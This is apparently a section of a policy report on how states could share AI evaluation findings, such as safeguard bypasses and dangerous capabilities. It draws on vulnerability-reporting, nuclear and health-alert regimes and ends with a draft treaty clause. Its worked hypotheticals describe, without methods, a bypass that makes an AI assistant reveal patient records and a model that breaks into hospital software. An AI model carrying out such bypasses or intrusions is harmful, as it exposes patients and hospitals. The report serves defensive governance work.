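The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also makes companies report flaws to governments. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix. The notices go through one platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency. The national team normally passes them on to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, but in exceptional cases it may delay this on security grounds.

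Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against an earlier draft in 2023. They feared that governments would accumulate unpatched flaws, which could be stolen or misused by spies, and they wanted the law to forbid using the reports to gather intelligence or carry out attacks. Their concern was reasonable, particularly in Germany, where the same ministry oversees the cyber-security office and the federal police.

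The European duty is still much less useful for spying than the Chinese one. It covers only flaws under active attack, so at least one attacker already knows about the flaw and the vendor has a strong reason to fix it quickly. The reports also normally go to several governments, and a flaw known to many response teams is a poor basis for a secret operation. The Chinese rule collects reports of new flaws in one ministry and restricts what anyone may send abroad.

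An AI reporting scheme could resemble either. If developers had to send the NSA every new bypass with working examples, and the agency had no duty to pass anything on, the scheme would be close to China's, whatever its purpose. A safer scheme would leave the method out of the first report and send that report to several states at once, as well as to people who could repair the fault. The law could also bar recipients from using a report to attack anyone, but partners would have no good way to check that recipients complied.

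### What AI proposals have promised so far

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 clearing house proposal is the most detailed plan for warning people about a danger that has no patch. Neither it nor the later CNAS proposal for handling bypasses provides for warning allies. The Canadian institute's July 2026 paper does include partner governments, but it has no deadline and is not binding.

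The newest commitment is the Paris Call, which governments and companies agreed to on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six states, without Britain or Japan, and ten companies. On either count, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

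The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This would make it easier to compare a British score with a Canadian one. But the text does not define "non-sensitive", and a government is most likely to call findings sensitive when its partners most need them.

The declaration commits its signatories to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but its detailed provisions are weaker. In these, the signatories only recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and other "precursor signals of serious harm", and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, with no deadline. A model that breaks into a simulated hospital has harmed nobody, so a government that preferred silence could argue that the result was not an incident. Canada could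 reply that the result was exactly the sort of precursor signal the text describes, but only if it knew about the result.

A declaration from a single meeting was never likely to have the machinery of a treaty. Still, governments wrote the nuclear convention in five months, and it obliged every party to name a contact point that is available at all hours. (They had the advantage of a radioactive cloud over Europe.)

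### Finding out what nobody shared

In autumn 2017 monitoring stations detected radioactive ruthenium-106 over Europe. *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, a notice from the French nuclear regulator ASN, put the number of affected countries at fourteen or more. Ruthenium-106 isn't normally in the air, so somebody must have released it. The 1986 convention requires the source country to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency, but no country had done so.

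Simulations by several countries pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at a large plant called Mayak. Russian officials denied that Mayak was responsible. According to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, European regulators asked their Russian counterpart about taking measurements on site and did not get a positive answer, and an international commission set up by a Russian institute reached no joint conclusion. For *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (2020), Hopp, Zok and colleagues analysed an air filter from Vienna. The mix of ruthenium isotopes matched spent fuel from a Russian-designed type of civilian reactor, and they concluded that Mayak was the most likely source. When they published, almost three years after the release, no country had accepted responsibility.

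Russia could perhaps have argued that it had no duty to report, because the convention covers releases that could matter for another state's safety and ASN found no health risk in France. But Russia denied the accident altogether, and its neighbours could challenge the denial only because the cloud had crossed the border by itself, which a secret evaluation finding would not do.

A partner can try to make the same discovery by testing in parallel. Suppose one of the ten members of the international network of institutes is keeping a bypass secret, and each of the other nine has a 20 per cent chance of finding it within a year. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is

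1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 87 per cent.

The real figure would be lower, because the institutes use similar methods and some are much smaller than others. They also can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets them. A discovery by Japan's institute helps Canada only if Japan shares it.

A later audit works well if the records are complete. Suppose an institute's register contains 40 findings, of which it wrongly withheld 5, and an inspector picks 8 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the five is

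1 − (35/40 × 34/39 × … × 28/33) ≈ 69 per cent.

If the institute never entered the five in the register, an inspector has no chance of finding them there. An inspector should therefore also look at records that the institute doesn't control, such as the developer's logs of who used its test model. An audit also requires the audited state to give inspectors access, as the European regulators found.

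Partners can compare dates once a secret comes out, as health researchers have done with outbreaks. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks in global health surveillance systems associated with country transparency?* compared the timing of official WHO reports with that of reports on ProMED-mail, an informal network that circulates outbreak news. The gap between the two was associated with countries' civil liberties and level of human development, and it narrowed as states took up the health regulations.

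The difficulty with AI findings is getting an honest date. If Britain finds a bypass in May, the American centre could claim to have found it a week earlier when it had known since March. Cryptography offers a partial remedy. On the day of each finding, an institute joins its report to a long random number, runs both through a standard function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the fingerprint. When the institute later shares the report and the random number, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the report existed on that day. This exposes a false date, but an institute can still hide a finding by not publishing a fingerprint for it.

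A pattern would be more persuasive than one pair of dates. Suppose joint exercises show that American testers usually find about 60 per cent of the bypasses that British testers find. If Britain then finds 20 in a year, about 12 should also appear in American warnings. If only 3 do, chance is a very unlikely explanation. This would not prove withholding, because the Americans might have been testing other models, but Britain would have good reason to ask.

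The health regulations let WHO act on reports from other sources and question the state concerned, which has 24 hours to reply. On 1 January 2020, after seeing public reports, WHO asked China about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, after the deadline. If a state refuses WHO's help, the amended regulations also direct WHO to share what it knows with other states when the risk justifies it. The United States rejected those amendments in July 2025. No organization has comparable powers over AI evaluation findings.

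### A model clause

The clause below is this report's own draft for states whose institutes already test AI models together. It combines the designs that fail in different ways.

1. A covered finding is an evaluation finding that a hostile party could use to cause serious harm in a partner state. It stays covered if another agency takes it over or classifies it.
2. Within five business days of confirming a covered finding, the finder's state sends every partner a notice of the kind of finding, the systems at risk, its severity and useful precautions. The notice may leave out the method. No contract with a developer may forbid it.
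3. The state may delay a notice once, by up to 60 days, if a fix is on its way and the notice would reveal the weakness, or if a minister certifies that an intelligence or military operation depends on secrecy. Every delay ends at least 14 days before the model's public release.
4. The method follows when a fix is ready, or 60 days after the notice if that is sooner, to each partner institute that can store it securely. Partners may use it only for defence.
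5. The state enters each covered finding in a numbered register on the day it confirms it. An independent reviewer inspects the register twice a year. The state publishes how many findings it shared on time, delayed and still holds, with the age of the oldest.

Suppose the American centre confirms on Monday 5 April 2027 that a bypass makes an American company's AI assistant reveal any patient record it can access. The centre tells the company that day. Under the VEP's charter, the bypass would then count as publicly known, and nobody would have to tell Canada. Under the clause, a notice is due by Monday 12 April. The notice advises hospitals to disconnect the assistant from patient files, and Canadian hospitals do so. The company improves its filters on Friday 30 April, and the centre sends the method to Canada's institute. A week later, the institute discovers that the method also works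 on a Canadian company's model, which the American company had no reason to check.

The capability finding is a harder case. On Monday 3 May 2027 the centre confirms that an unreleased model breaks into the hospital program in seven attempts out of ten. The developer plans to release the model on Tuesday 1 June. The NSA classifies the result on 5 May, but the commitment still covers it. The notice is due on 10 May, but the defence secretary certifies that an operation depends on secrecy. A full delay would last until 9 July, more than five weeks after attackers could buy the model. The 14-day rule therefore requires the notice to go out by Tuesday 18 May, two weeks before the release.

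Canada then has only two weeks to take old scanners off the network and press hospitals to install overdue patches. It has longer to prepare for open models with the same ability, which at the recent pace would appear between October 2027 and January 2028.

The clause has weak points. The NSA could decide that seven out of ten does not amount to serious harm, and the reviewer would learn this only if somebody had recorded the decision. A developer could bring its release forward. Paragraph 4 would also require the centre to share its testing method by mid-July, and the US government would probably refuse, since the method is what most resembles a stockpiled exploit.

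A state that wouldn't sign all of these commitments might accept the notice, the register and the published count, which reveal no methods. It could still leave a finding out of the register, but officials would have to break a written rule and rely on everyone who had run the test to keep quiet. Today they can withhold the same finding without breaking any promise.
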